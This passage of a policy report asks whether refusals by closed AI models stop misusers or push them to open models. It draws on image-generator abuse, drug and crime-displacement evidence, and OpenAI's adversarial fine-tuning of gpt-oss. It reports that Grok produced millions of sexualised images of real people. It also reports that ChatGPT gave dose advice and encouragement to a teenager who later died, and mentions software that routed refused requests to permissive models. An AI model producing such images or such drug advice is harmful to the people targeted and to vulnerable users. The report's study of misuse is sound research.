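AI companies can investigate only what happens on their own services. Suppose that, out of 100 attackers using closed models, 40 switch to open models on their own computers and 60 stay. If the companies catch half of those who stay, they will report 30 attackers, all using closed models. Readers might wrongly conclude that attackers never switch.

Anthropic says that the cases it publishes are notable and novel rather than typical. A lab also benefits from showing that its safeguards work and that its rivals' models are more permissive, and a security company benefits when the threat looks serious. The published cases are therefore a poor basis for estimating how many attackers use each kind of model, even if each one is accurate.

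Investigators sometimes learn only by luck that an attacker used other models. Unit 42 discovered the hacker in Zhuhai only because the AI agent accidentally put the hacker's files on the open internet. Without that mistake, OpenAI would have known only that it had disabled an account, and might have assumed the attacker had given up.

Even when an attack shows signs of AI use, investigators may not be able to tell which model was used. Google Threat Intelligence Group found criminals preparing to exploit a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. Google was confident they had used AI, partly because the code had the textbook style of a language model and included an invented severity score. It did not believe they had used Gemini, but could not say which model they had used.

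Forum studies avoid some of this bias, since members can discuss any model. But people who post about a tool may not use it, and successful criminals may see no reason to advertise their methods. The computers that police seize from suspects could be a better source. They may contain open models and records of what the suspects asked them, along with traces of closed services. But this evidence would cover only people the police had caught.

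### Whom does a restriction stop, delay or move?

The table gives rough judgements based on this evidence. The effect depends mainly on whether an open model is already good enough for the task.

| Malicious user | If an open model can do the task | If only a frontier model can |
|---|---|---|
| Impulsive individuals | Stops some | Stops most |
| Fraudsters, spammers and propagandists | Moves them, at little cost to them | Seldom applies, because their tasks are easy |
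| Organised cybercriminals | Moves those who don't steal or buy access | Delays most until open models catch up |
| State-backed groups | Moves them, if they haven't already moved | Delays those who can't get in with false accounts |
| Novices seeking biological or chemical weapons | Stops the less persistent and moves the rest | Delays the persistent and stops the rest |
| Trained scientists doing dangerous research | Moves them or leaves them with a lab's weaker models | Limits the help they get until open models catch up |

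The judgements about impulsive people and novices are the least certain, because there is little evidence about either group. These judgements matter a great deal if, as Commey's results suggest, much of a restriction's value comes from stopping people who give up easily.

The table also assumes that attackers have to find another model themselves, but the biology platform's software found one for its users. If ordinary chat apps began sending refused requests to a more permissive model, even someone acting on impulse could end up using one without knowing it. Labs could try to cut off such apps by closing the accounts they need to access the labs' models, but the biology platform's quick return suggests this would be difficult.

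## What happened when image generators were restricted and Stable Diffusion was not?

Image generators are the closest precedent for the disputes of 2026. In April 2022 OpenAI released DALL-E 2, a model that turns written descriptions into pictures, with strict limits on its use. Four months later another company gave away Stable Diffusion, a similar model that anyone could run without limits. Researchers have since had time to study who misused each model.

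### Did the open release change what OpenAI did?

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes DALL-E 2's several layers of safeguards. OpenAI filtered sexual images out of the training data, blocked prompts that were explicit or named celebrities, checked the generated images, and suspended suspicious accounts.

OpenAI gave people access to DALL·E gradually, starting with 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, then adding 1,000 a week. On 20 July it began inviting a million people from its waiting list, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022).

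On 22 August the start-up Stability AI published the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, which could run on most recent consumer hardware (Open Future, *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license*, 2022). A few days earlier, ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) had pointed out that Stable Diffusion lacked the filters that kept DALL-E 2 from depicting public figures. The download included a filter for sexual images, but users could easily switch it off.

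OpenAI dropped DALL-E's waiting list on 28 September, 37 days after Stable Diffusion came out. The timing suggests that competition played a part, and a commenter quoted in the blog post *DALL-E Now Available Without Waitlist* (2022) thought that DALL-E had "missed the boat". OpenAI (2022) attributed the change to improvements in its filters and its methods for detecting misuse. It had also been widening access since the spring, and had begun admitting a million people before the public could download Stable Diffusion, so it might have dropped the waiting list that autumn even without Stable Diffusion.

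OpenAI relaxed only the limit on who could use DALL-E and kept its filters on sexual and violent images. Some users may have left for Stable Diffusion, but many more joined DALL-E. OpenAI reported 1.5 million users in late September (*DALL·E now available without waitlist*, 2022) and more than 3 million by 3 November (*DALL·E API now available in public beta*, 2022).

### What did people do with the open models?

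People made fake sexual images of others long before 2022, but convincing ones took time and skill. Stable Diffusion made them much easier to produce, especially once volunteers had built free tools for training the model to reproduce a particular person's appearance from a few photographs. Within months, online communities had formed to make such images. Kamachee and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had used DALL-E 2 to do this at scale, although researchers got some sexual content past its safeguards.

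*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted the altered versions of open image models on Civitai, a site where people share them. By December 2024, users had uploaded 34,439 versions labelled "Celebrity", which were meant to depict real people, and had downloaded them about 14.9 million times. It also looked more closely at 2,083 versions that depicted real people, all based on Stable Diffusion or Flux, a newer open model. Of these, 96% depicted women.

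These figures don't measure how much abuse occurred, because someone who downloads a model of a celebrity may use it to make no sexual images or thousands. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy", but Civitai banned sexual images of real people, so uploaders had a reason to hide a model's purpose.

Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied the anonymous forum 4chan over 41 days in early 2026 and found 24,105 sexual images and videos that they classified as AI-made fakes of real people. A commercial detector attributed about 42% of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family and 15% to Flux. It attributed two thirds of the videos to Wan, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The detector can make mistakes, and Cui and colleagues did not use it to trace partly altered photographs.

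About 56% of the material depicted people who weren't celebrities, compared with less than 5% in earlier research. Part of the difference is because MrDeepFakes, a major site in the earlier research, allowed only deepfakes of celebrities. But the finding shows that ordinary people are now common targets.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images and gets them removed, published its first report on AI-made images in October 2023. Its second report, in July 2024, documented fully synthetic videos for the first time, and these were jerky and easy to recognise. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes realistic videos as commonplace. Analysts identified 3,443 AI-made videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024.

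The growth rate depends heavily on what the IWF counts. Its total for AI-made images and videos rose by 14% in 2025, to 8,029, according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The number of reports containing such material rose by 154%, from 193 to 491, according to the IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). If the totals include the videos, the number of still images fell by about a third. Offenders may not have made fewer, because analysts record an image as AI-made only when its source or metadata shows that it is, and they probably miss more as the images become more realistic.

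The IWF says open-source models, which run unmonitored on an offender's own computer, remain the "tool of choice". Analysts have seen offenders advise each other against cloud services such as xAI's chatbot Grok because the providers could trace them. Some forums ban members who try to use these services.

Many people who want a fake nude use a nudify service, a website or app that makes one from a photograph of a clothed person, rather than running a model themselves. The research company Graphika found that 34 providers had more than 24 million visitors in September 2023. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that ten leading sites had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier.

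According to Fortune (2023), Graphika linked the growth of these services to the release of open image models, which app developers could use for free. This explanation is plausible, but it leaves open what share of the services run on open models. Customers of any that do can use an open model without installing one.

### Did refused users move, or did free tools create new abusers?

DALL-E 2 blocked sexual requests from the start, so no group of abusers ever had access to it for that purpose and then lost it. Some people whose requests it blocked probably went to Stable Diffusion, but none of these studies followed them. Other abusers had used Photoshop or face-swapping software before 2022 and got a better tool.

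The evidence that easy tools brought in new abusers is stronger. In 2024, fake sexual images spread through more than 200 schools, universities and other institutions in South Korea, and more than 80% of the people arrested were teenagers, according to the IWF. Probably few of them were skilled photo editors whom DALL-E's filters had blocked. The IWF also cites a study in 11 countries in which at least 1.2 million children disclosed that someone had turned their pictures into sexual deepfakes within the past year.

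New abusers don't need much skill if they can rely on someone else's. On 4chan, people who can't make the images post requests, and a small group of experienced users fulfil them. The most prolific of them produced 780 items in the 41 days. On Civitai, a single user had uploaded 975 of the "Celebrity" models.

This complicates the break-even formula, which treats each malicious user separately. Suppose a restriction sends one skilled person to an open model while 99 others give up, but the skilled person then makes images for all 99. The diversion share is only 1%, yet the restriction has prevented almost nothing. A nudify service can make images for thousands of customers in the same way.

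The offenders whom the IWF observed, by contrast, use open models largely because they fear surveillance, so they would probably avoid a closed service even if it refused no requests. Loosening the service's filters would not bring them back to where a company could monitor them.

### Why did a closed service produce so much abuse?

By late 2025, free tools for making sexual fakes had been available for more than three years. If availability were all that mattered, another service with weak limits should have added little.

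On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Users of his social network, X, could ask Grok to alter a photograph, and it would post the result publicly. Many asked it to undress women and children. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. It estimates that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women.

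The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, used a broader definition that included men and children. It examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. From this sample, it estimated that about 3 million of the total were sexualised, including 23,000 of children. The figure for children is based on 101 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it about a fifth too high or too low.

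For comparison, MrDeepFakes, one of the largest forums for sexual fakes, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. The two numbers measure different things, because many of Grok's images showed people in swimwear or underwear, while the forum's videos were pornographic. Also, nobody can count the images that people make with open models and never share. Grok may not have caused more harm than all the open tools together, but it clearly added a great deal.

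Convenience probably explains most of this. The tool was inside an app that people already had open, it required no skill, and its owner had just advertised the idea to a huge audience. Most of these users probably would not otherwise have installed Stable Diffusion or looked for a nudify site. But the people posting fakes on 4chan later that winter still relied mainly on open models.

Kamachee and colleagues had already rejected a version of the displacement argument, which they call "cat-out-of-the-bag", because they think friction reduces harm even when it can't prevent all of it. The Grok surge, which began after they had collected their main data, supports their view. Strict limits on Grok would have prevented many of these images, even though anyone could have downloaded a model to make them.

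X eventually added limits. On 8 January it allowed only paying users to make images with Grok's account, and the number of images fell significantly. On 14 January it barred requests for real people in revealing clothing. After that, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis, though it still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The new rules did not cover Grok's own app or website, where users could continue in private, so some of the abuse may have moved there. Conger and colleagues did not trace where users went, so we can't tell how many gave up.

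### Have later limits worked?

Stability AI tried to make its open model safer by removing adult images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. Users complained that the new model was poor at sexual content and at depicting celebrities, and many stayed with the old one. For the next major version, SDXL, Stability AI appears to have gone back to training on sexual images, though it did not disclose this. Kamachee and colleagues counted the altered versions of each model on Civitai.

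| Model | Released | Adult images filtered out? | Altered versions tagged as sexual | Sexual versions per 100 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | August–October 2022 | No effective filtering | 37,075 | 49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | From November 2022 | Yes | 186 | 20 |
| SDXL | July 2023 | Not disclosed | 19,015 | 69 |

The last column suggests that filtering had a smaller effect than the drop from 37,075 to 186 would indicate. The figures imply about 76,000 non-sexual versions of the first model and only about 930 of the second. People had largely abandoned Stable Diffusion 2 for all purposes, not just for sexual images. Its ratio of sexual to non-sexual versions was less than half that of the first model, which may be closer to the effect of the filtering itself.

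This is also the clearest case of displacement in the history of image generators, and it took place between two versions of the same open model. Stability AI couldn't withdraw the first version, so people who disliked the restriction could keep using it. Other developers have since filtered their data with less success. Alibaba said in one sentence that it had filtered inappropriate content from Wan's training data, yet Wan became the leading open model for sexual videos.

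In May 2025, under pressure from new regulations and payment companies, the model-hosting site Civitai banned models designed to depict real people. Users then saved more than 5,000 of them and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some remained for nearly five months. Hawkins and colleagues had counted about seven times as many on Civitai, so the ban may still have made many models harder to find.

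Some removed models were also available outside Hugging Face. Cui and colleagues found an archive that still offered sexual models after their original hosts had deleted them. The hosts had deleted 63% of the sexual models in the archive at least once. The archive contains only models that somebody saved, so this figure doesn't show what share of deleted models survive.

The best direct test of displacement concerns websites, not models. In April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images, real or fake, without consent. The website MrDeepFakes shut down within a week, saying that a service provider had cut it off. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared activity on three other sites with the level expected without these events, estimated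 from changes in those sites' sections for other kinds of pornography.

Posts and requests for sexual fakes rose above the estimates, and the increases lasted. On one site, however, the rise began before the House vote, so something else probably contributed. The study also didn't measure how much activity disappeared with MrDeepFakes, only how much the other sites gained, so total activity could have fallen. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro saw no sign that any of the three sites was removing images. People had heard about a new law, but nobody had yet enforced it against the sites they used.

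Nudify services have also survived considerable pressure. Lakatos found in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* that some had closed but the industry as a whole had adapted. Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph*, which covers August 2025 to March 2026, calls the services "tenacious and adaptive".

The European Union's ban on nudification apps has applied only since 2 December 2026, too recently for anyone to have measured its effect. If convenience matters as much elsewhere as it did with Grok, closing the easiest services could stop many casual users, even if committed ones run a model at home. Regulators also have fewer targets than the number of sites suggests. ISD's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) reports that a small number of connected groups often run the sites on shared hosting, though their legal arrangements help them evade enforcement. Meta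 could also make the services harder to find by refusing their advertisements. Indicator counted more than 25,000 advertisements for nudify tools on Meta's platforms in 2025.

### How do image generators differ from text models?

An abuser needs much less hardware to switch to an open image model than to one of the strongest open text models. Stable Diffusion could run on a home computer in 2022, so someone making images can get good results without a hosting service. Most people who want to use the strongest open text models need one.

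The harm also doesn't require more capable models. A still image that was convincing enough to humiliate someone in 2022 is convincing enough now, and the victim has no equivalent of a security patch. DALL-E's limits therefore delayed people willing to switch by about four months, from April to August 2022, and no later restriction on still images could delay them further. In cybersecurity, by contrast, defenders can fix the flaws that today's models find, so restricting each more capable closed model may delay attackers again.

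Video generation gave developers a second chance to prepare for this misuse. The IWF notes that open models trail commercial ones by several months, and that offenders later benefit from advances that first appear in closed models. The delay was short, judging by the jump from 13 abuse videos to 3,443 in a single year. Kamachee and colleagues found that developers made little use of that time. None of the ten popular open video models they examined had reported tests for sexual content after users altered the model, although altered image models were already a major source of abusive still images.

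Restricting sexual fakes hinders legitimate users less than restricting hacking does. A filter that blocks attack code can also obstruct a security team in an emergency, as Hugging Face discovered. No comparable profession needs to make nude images from photographs of strangers, and the IWF sees no positive use for nudify tools. Broad filters can still block harmless pictures, such as satire of a politician or a nude painting. But a developer that refuses to make sexual images of real people gives up little of value, so the refusal can be worthwhile even if it stops only people who would not have looked for another tool.

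## Do drug prohibition, harm reduction and other bans tell us what to expect?

Critics of strict refusals often compare them to drug prohibition. When a government bans a drug, some users buy it from dealers, who may sell it at an unknown strength or mixed with something worse. Many public health workers therefore prefer to accept that some people will use drugs and make that use less dangerous. By the same reasoning, a lab should answer risky requests with its safeguards in place, because the user will otherwise ask a model that has none.

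This approach to drugs is called harm reduction. Harm Reduction International, which campaigns for it, says in *What is Harm Reduction?* that such services aim to minimise the damage from both drug use and drug laws, and help people without requiring them to stop using drugs first. By its count, 93 countries have programmes that supply clean needles, 94 offer treatment with substitutes such as methadone, and 18 have rooms where people can take drugs under supervision.

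### Harm reduction and chatbots

Julia Etkin and Vincent Joralemon apply the idea directly to AI in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI* (2026). They argue that refusing all questions about drug interactions "drives patients toward less reliable sources". They want chatbots to follow the standard for American doctors, who may not prescribe banned drugs but may advise patients who take them. A chatbot would explain how to test a drug for fentanyl, but would still refuse to explain how to make methamphetamine.

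Etkin and Joralemon offer no data on where people go after a refusal, and in one well-known case the user went back to the same chatbot. Filter's *Harm Reduction Without Humans?* (2026) describes how Sam Nelson, an 18-year-old Californian, asked ChatGPT in 2023 how much kratom, a plant-based drug, he should take. ChatGPT refused, but he kept returning over the next 18 months, and it began to give him advice on doses and even encouragement. In May 2025 he died from a combination of alcohol, Xanax and kratom that he had discussed with ChatGPT hours earlier.

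A single case can't show what most people do, and no harm reduction worker would defend the advice he got. But it shows that answering inside a closed service is safer only if the answers are good. Filter contrasts ChatGPT with Drugbot, a chatbot that the British charity Cranstoun developed with a digital health company. Drugbot gives information about using drugs but not about buying or making them, and it directs people to human help if it detects signs of an overdose.

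The two camps' positions on self-harm are closer than their slogans. Miessler, who defends refusals, wants the model to decline and then ask the person what is going on, which is close to what a harm reduction service would do.

### Bans that moved people elsewhere

The best evidence that a restriction can backfire comes from the painkiller OxyContin. People who misused it often crushed the pills to release a 12-hour dose at once. In 2010 its manufacturer introduced a version that was hard to crush or dissolve, and stopped distributing the old one. Alpert, Powell and Pacula studied the effects of this change in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (2018).

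The change was nationwide, so they had no unaffected states to use for comparison. Instead, they compared states where OxyContin misuse had been much more common with states where it had been less common. If the new pill pushed people to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where misuse had been highest. Before 2010, heroin deaths had been at similar levels and followed similar trends in both groups. From 2011, heroin deaths rose faster in the high-misuse states.

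The national heroin death rate rose by 101% between 2010 and 2013. Alpert and colleagues estimate that it would have risen by 21% without the new pill, so they attribute as much as 80% of the increase to it. OxyContin misuse fell by about 40%, but they found no net fall in overdose deaths.

The 80% is an upper figure, which Alpert and colleagues reached by extrapolating to a hypothetical state with no OxyContin misuse. Heroin had also been getting cheaper. According to the *Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions to the Overdose Epidemic*, one study found that the inflation-adjusted price of a pure gram fell from $1,368 in 1993 to $688 in 2008. Cheaper heroin probably made switching easier, but it doesn't explain the difference between states, because prices did not change differently where OxyContin misuse had been high. The estimated effect on total overdose deaths is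 also imprecise, so the new pill may have raised or lowered them somewhat.

Still, this is an example of the strong reading of the displacement argument, or close to it, even though not everyone switched. Alpert and colleagues cite a small survey of 153 OxyContin users, in which 33% said they had replaced it with other drugs after the change. Of those, 70% had moved to heroin, which is about 23% of the whole group. Heroin is more lethal than OxyContin, so a modest diversion share could cancel the benefit. In the break-even formula, O was larger than F.

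Alpert and colleagues think the new pill might do more good in the long run by deterring new users, though their data cover only the first three years after the switch. They recommend treating addiction and restricting substitutes as well, and do not conclude that the manufacturer should have kept selling the old pill.

Age checks on pornography sites are a closer match to AI restrictions, because users can switch to another website. From January 2023, Louisiana and more than 20 other US states passed laws requiring these checks. Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, compared Google searches in these states with searches in a weighted mix of states without such laws. After three months, searches for the largest site that complied had fallen by 51%, while searches for a large site that did not comply had risen by 48.1% and searches for VPNs by 23.6%.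 Italians had similarly looked for VPNs when their government blocked ChatGPT.

The first two figures are percentages of different totals, so they don't by themselves show almost complete displacement. If the compliant site started with 100 searches and the other site with 60, the first would lose 51 and the second would gain 29, a little over half of the loss. Lang and colleagues think that overall consumption probably fell. But some people who seem to have stopped may have been using a VPN, which can make them appear to be in another state.

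The search data also don't show users' ages, so we can't tell whether the people who moved to the other site were adults or the children the laws were meant to protect. The Phoenix Center, an American policy institute, suspects that the laws may obstruct adults more than minors, who are especially good at using VPNs. It adds that free VPNs can create privacy and security risks.

### Bans that mostly worked

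Police and criminologists have argued for decades about displacement, which is when offenders who are blocked from one crime commit another instead. For example, thieves might steal from something else if a town puts better locks on its parking meters. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that made particular crimes harder to commit. They found that displacement was the exception, and when it did occur, it tended to be smaller than the reduction in crime.

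The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* reports that the evaluations contained 572 checks for displacement, because many covered more than one kind. Researchers found some displacement in 26% of the checks and the opposite, a "diffusion of benefits", in 27%. In those cases, crime also fell in places or against targets that the measure did not cover. Offenders may not know how far a crackdown extends, so they become more careful everywhere. An attacker who loses a Claude account might similarly assume that every other service monitors its users as closely.

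The 26% is the share of checks that found any displacement, not the share of crime that moved. Guerette and Bowers could compare the size of the two effects in only 13 studies. Researchers can also miss displacement when offenders move to another police district or take up a crime that few victims report, such as online fraud.

Nearly half of the checks looked for crime moving from one place to another, usually nearby. Distance can deter a burglar who doesn't know the next town's streets, but it doesn't stop people from switching chatbots. Swedish cheque fraud may be a more relevant case, because the offenders wanted money and had other ways to get it. New identification procedures greatly reduced the fraud, and researchers found no sign that offenders had switched to any of a range of other crimes.

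Suicide by household gas in Britain provides a stronger test, because few acts are as serious. The gas once contained enough carbon monoxide to kill, and in 1963, 40% of suicides in England and Wales used it. Suppliers then gradually removed the carbon monoxide. Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, report that suicides fell 35%, from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while they were rising in most other European countries. By 1975, almost none involved gas.

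Gas suicides fell by nearly 2,300 a year, while suicides by all other methods rose by about 260. Even if everyone behind that increase would otherwise have used gas, displacement would have offset only about 12% of the reduction. Other methods had been available all along, so the existence of an alternative did not mean that people would turn to it.

The national totals hide some variation. Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, found that gas suicides fell in every age and sex group between 1960 and 1971, but that suicides by other methods rose markedly in some groups, which suggested that some people had switched methods. The change in the gas supply also seemed to have less effect in Scotland and the Netherlands. Clarke and Mayhew, in *Crime as Opportunity* (1989), concluded that an unrelated rise in suicides by other methods had hidden the effect there. That may be right, but it is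 hard to prove, because displacement would also increase suicides by other methods.

### Banned communities that moved

In some cases a ban shrinks a group and makes what remains of it worse. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) examines two communities that the discussion site Reddit had shut out. One supported Donald Trump, and the other was for "incels", men who blame women and society for their lack of a partner. Leaders of both set up their own websites and urged members to move there.

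Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compared more than 6 million posts from the 120 days before each move and the 120 days after it. Daily posts dropped by 55% in the Trump community and 73% in the incel one, and fewer newcomers joined. The members who remained posted more often on average, but when the researchers matched usernames across the old and new sites, they found that the people who moved had already been unusually active. The typical matched member posted about 43% less after the move in the Trump community and about 31% less in the incel one.

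The Trump community's tone also became harsher. Among its posts that mentioned favourite targets, such as Democrats, the share that software rated as toxic jumped by about 42% from its earlier level, then began to decline gradually. The incel community showed no significant change in toxicity.

If posting fell by 55% and the toxic share rose by 42%, the number of toxic posts would still have fallen by about a third. But counting posts may be the wrong way to measure the harm, because a few hundred committed people on a site without moderators could organise something worse than a much larger crowd on Reddit. AI restrictions may sort people in the same way, with the most determined attackers among those who move to an uncensored model.

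### What predicts displacement?

Four things seem to explain most of the difference between these cases.

The first is how strong the need is and how long it lasts. A suicidal crisis can be overwhelming and still pass, whereas a person dependent on opioids needs another dose tomorrow. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing expects people with addictions and career criminals to look for another opportunity, and opportunists to give up.

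How closely the substitute resembles the original also matters. Heroin acts on the body much as OxyContin does, and pornography sites are much alike. A new forum for incels was a poorer replacement for Reddit, because people browsing Reddit might have come across the incel community there and joined.

Switching also takes effort, including finding out that an alternative exists. Offenders tend to stay with the places, targets and methods they know. Even highly motivated ones need time to learn something new, so there is less crime in the meantime.

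How much harm results from switching depends on how dangerous the substitute is, though that danger has little to do with how many people switch. The reformulated OxyContin pill failed to reduce deaths largely because the substitute, heroin, was so dangerous.

The table applies these predictors to three groups of AI users. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections, not measurements.

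| | Strength of the need | Closeness of the substitute | Effort to switch | Danger of the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Usually weak | High for everyday tasks | Low | Low for most, high for people in crisis |
| Impulsive misusers | Strong but brief | High, because their tasks are easy | High for someone who hasn't planned ahead | Low if the new model also refuses, high if it doesn't |
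| Determined attackers | Strong and lasting | High for fraud, lower for the hardest hacking | Low for skilled people | Less capable, but possibly unmonitored |

Ordinary users most resemble visitors to pornography sites. They can find a similar service with one search, so many will use it for whatever the first one refused. Most lose little by switching. The exception is a person in distress who ends up with a chatbot that handles the conversation badly. Etkin and Joralemon's argument for careful answers is most convincing in this case.

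For impulsive misusers, household gas is the better comparison. A refusal may stop them if the impulse passes before they find another model. This depends on the most popular chatbots all refusing, since someone who already has three of them on their phone can switch with hardly any effort.

Like OxyContin users, many determined attackers will keep looking until something works. An article from the New York radio station WNYC relays a report that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack in the United States. Nobody knows whether the claim was true, or whether a closed model had refused him first. But an open model is usually weaker than the frontier model it replaces, whereas heroin was stronger than the drug it replaced. Restricting a frontier model is therefore less likely to backfire than changing the OxyContin pill was,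 unless the lab's monitoring had been preventing a great deal of harm.

### Where does the comparison with drugs fail?

The most important difference is who gets hurt. Harm reduction services, such as clean needle programs, mainly protect the person who takes the drug, but nothing equivalent makes ransomware safer for the hospital it shuts down. Supervising an attacker helps the victims only if the supervisor notices the attack and stops it. The case for serving users rather than turning them away is therefore much stronger when they ask about drugs or self-harm than when they ask about hacking or weapons.

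Every dose of a drug also has to be made, smuggled and sold, so restricting the supply usually raises the price and discourages some users, even if others switch. A model's weights can be copied for almost nothing, so removing them from one website doesn't make the remaining copies scarcer. Running the largest models still costs money, so restrictions on hosts and hardware might limit their use. Alpert and colleagues also studied a product that no other company could start making, whereas customers who leave a restricted AI model may give a rival the money to build a better one.

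Most uses of AI involve no addiction. A programmer whose request fails doesn't suffer withdrawal, and can drop the task or do it by hand. For this reason, extrapolating from the OxyContin study would probably overstate how many AI users would switch, though the prospect of money can make a professional criminal search for an alternative almost as persistently as someone with an addiction.

However, a larger share of AI users might switch than the drug evidence suggests. To replace OxyContin with heroin, people had to break the law, find a dealer and inject or inhale something of unknown strength, and most of those in the survey did not do it. According to the WNYC article, the sites offering altered models "are not black markets". Someone whom Claude has refused can open another model in a browser without breaking any law.

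Open models also keep improving. Carbon monoxide, by contrast, never returned to the British gas supply, so the protection against suicide lasted. For a persistent attacker, the gas case is a fair guide only until an open model catches up with the restricted one, though even then a refusal may stop people who act on impulse.

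## Can safety-tuned open models keep the users who leave?

One proposal is that responsible developers should publish good open-weight models with safeguards built in, much as some harm reduction services give people methadone because it is safer than heroin. Even if some people leave closed models whatever the labs do, many of them could move to an open model that refuses to help with weapons and responds with care to someone in distress.

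Releasing safety-tuned open models only works if people choose them over DeepSeek or Qwen and leave the safeguards on. The release also must not help attackers more than it protects everyone else.

Developers have reasons to publish safety-tuned open models even if these draw no one away from less safe ones. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* argues that safety-tested open models let more people shape and study AI, and keep expertise from concentrating in a few labs.

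### How did OpenAI test gpt-oss?

The best test of the proposal so far is gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. The larger one, gpt-oss-120b, runs on a single data-centre chip, and the smaller, gpt-oss-20b, runs on a computer with 16 GB of memory. OpenAI trained both to refuse dangerous requests but expected that attackers could undo this training, so before the release it tried to find out how dangerous an altered copy could become.

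*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b for misuse. The researchers assumed a skilled attacker who had at least a million dollars' worth of computing time but could not build such a model from scratch. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. For biology, they also trained it to search the web and to find errors that another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted into laboratory instructions. For hacking, they trained it on 264 competition puzzles.

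The altered biology model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" threshold, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help making a known biological threat. The extra training achieved little in hacking, where the altered model scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level puzzles and neither model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided.

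To estimate gpt-oss's marginal risk, OpenAI also compared it with open models already available to download. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that at least one of them scored close to the altered gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk but would not significantly advance what open models could do.

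This comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival models the same training for misuse. But they may have underestimated how dangerous gpt-oss could become, because their training sets were fairly small, their tools were simple, and they did not try to restore the dangerous material that OpenAI had removed from the original training data.

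The result also depended on when OpenAI made the comparison. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528, the strongest open model SecureBio considered. Two more Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out during the study, and OpenAI found them about as capable as the altered gpt-oss. Their release reduced the marginal risk of gpt-oss within weeks, although the model was no less dangerous.

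### What did outside reviewers criticise?

OpenAI asked SecureBio, METR (an AI evaluation organisation) and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent.

METR (2025) thought OpenAI had dealt with most of its urgent concerns, but objected that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for "High" capability. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore see that the altered gpt-oss scored below o3, but not how close either model came to the threshold.

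METR's review was also narrow. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR whether releasing the model was a good idea. Under a nondisclosure agreement, METR needed OpenAI's approval before publishing its account. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to a confidential draft, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

A reviewer recommended that OpenAI measure how well open models could fill in the answers that closed models refused to give. OpenAI declined because closed models rarely refused its test questions, most of which were harmless substitutes for dangerous ones. That is a reasonable objection to using those questions, but as a result nobody measured how much an attacker could gain by using a closed model for most of a project and gpt-oss for the parts the closed model refused.

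### Did people use gpt-oss instead of less safe models?

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counts 68.3 million downloads of the smaller gpt-oss model and 37.8 million of the larger one by 23 May 2026. The larger model had about six times as many downloads as its nearest competitor of similar size.

Downloads are only a rough guide to use, however, and one tiny Qwen model had 108 million, more than both gpt-oss models together. OpenAI's open models look less popular when measured by use. Aubakirova and colleagues report that they processed 1.65 trillion tokens on OpenRouter between November 2024 and November 2025, compared with 14.37 trillion for DeepSeek's. OpenAI's share was about 5% of the total for the ten leading open-model developers. But gpt-oss was available for less than four of those 13 months, so its share at the end of the period was probably higher.

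Scientists seldom chose gpt-oss as their only model. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million articles for papers that used language models in research. Among papers from the first half of 2026 that used a single family of models, 0.7% used gpt-oss and 22.0% used Qwen. Some of these researchers had probably chosen a model before gpt-oss came out.

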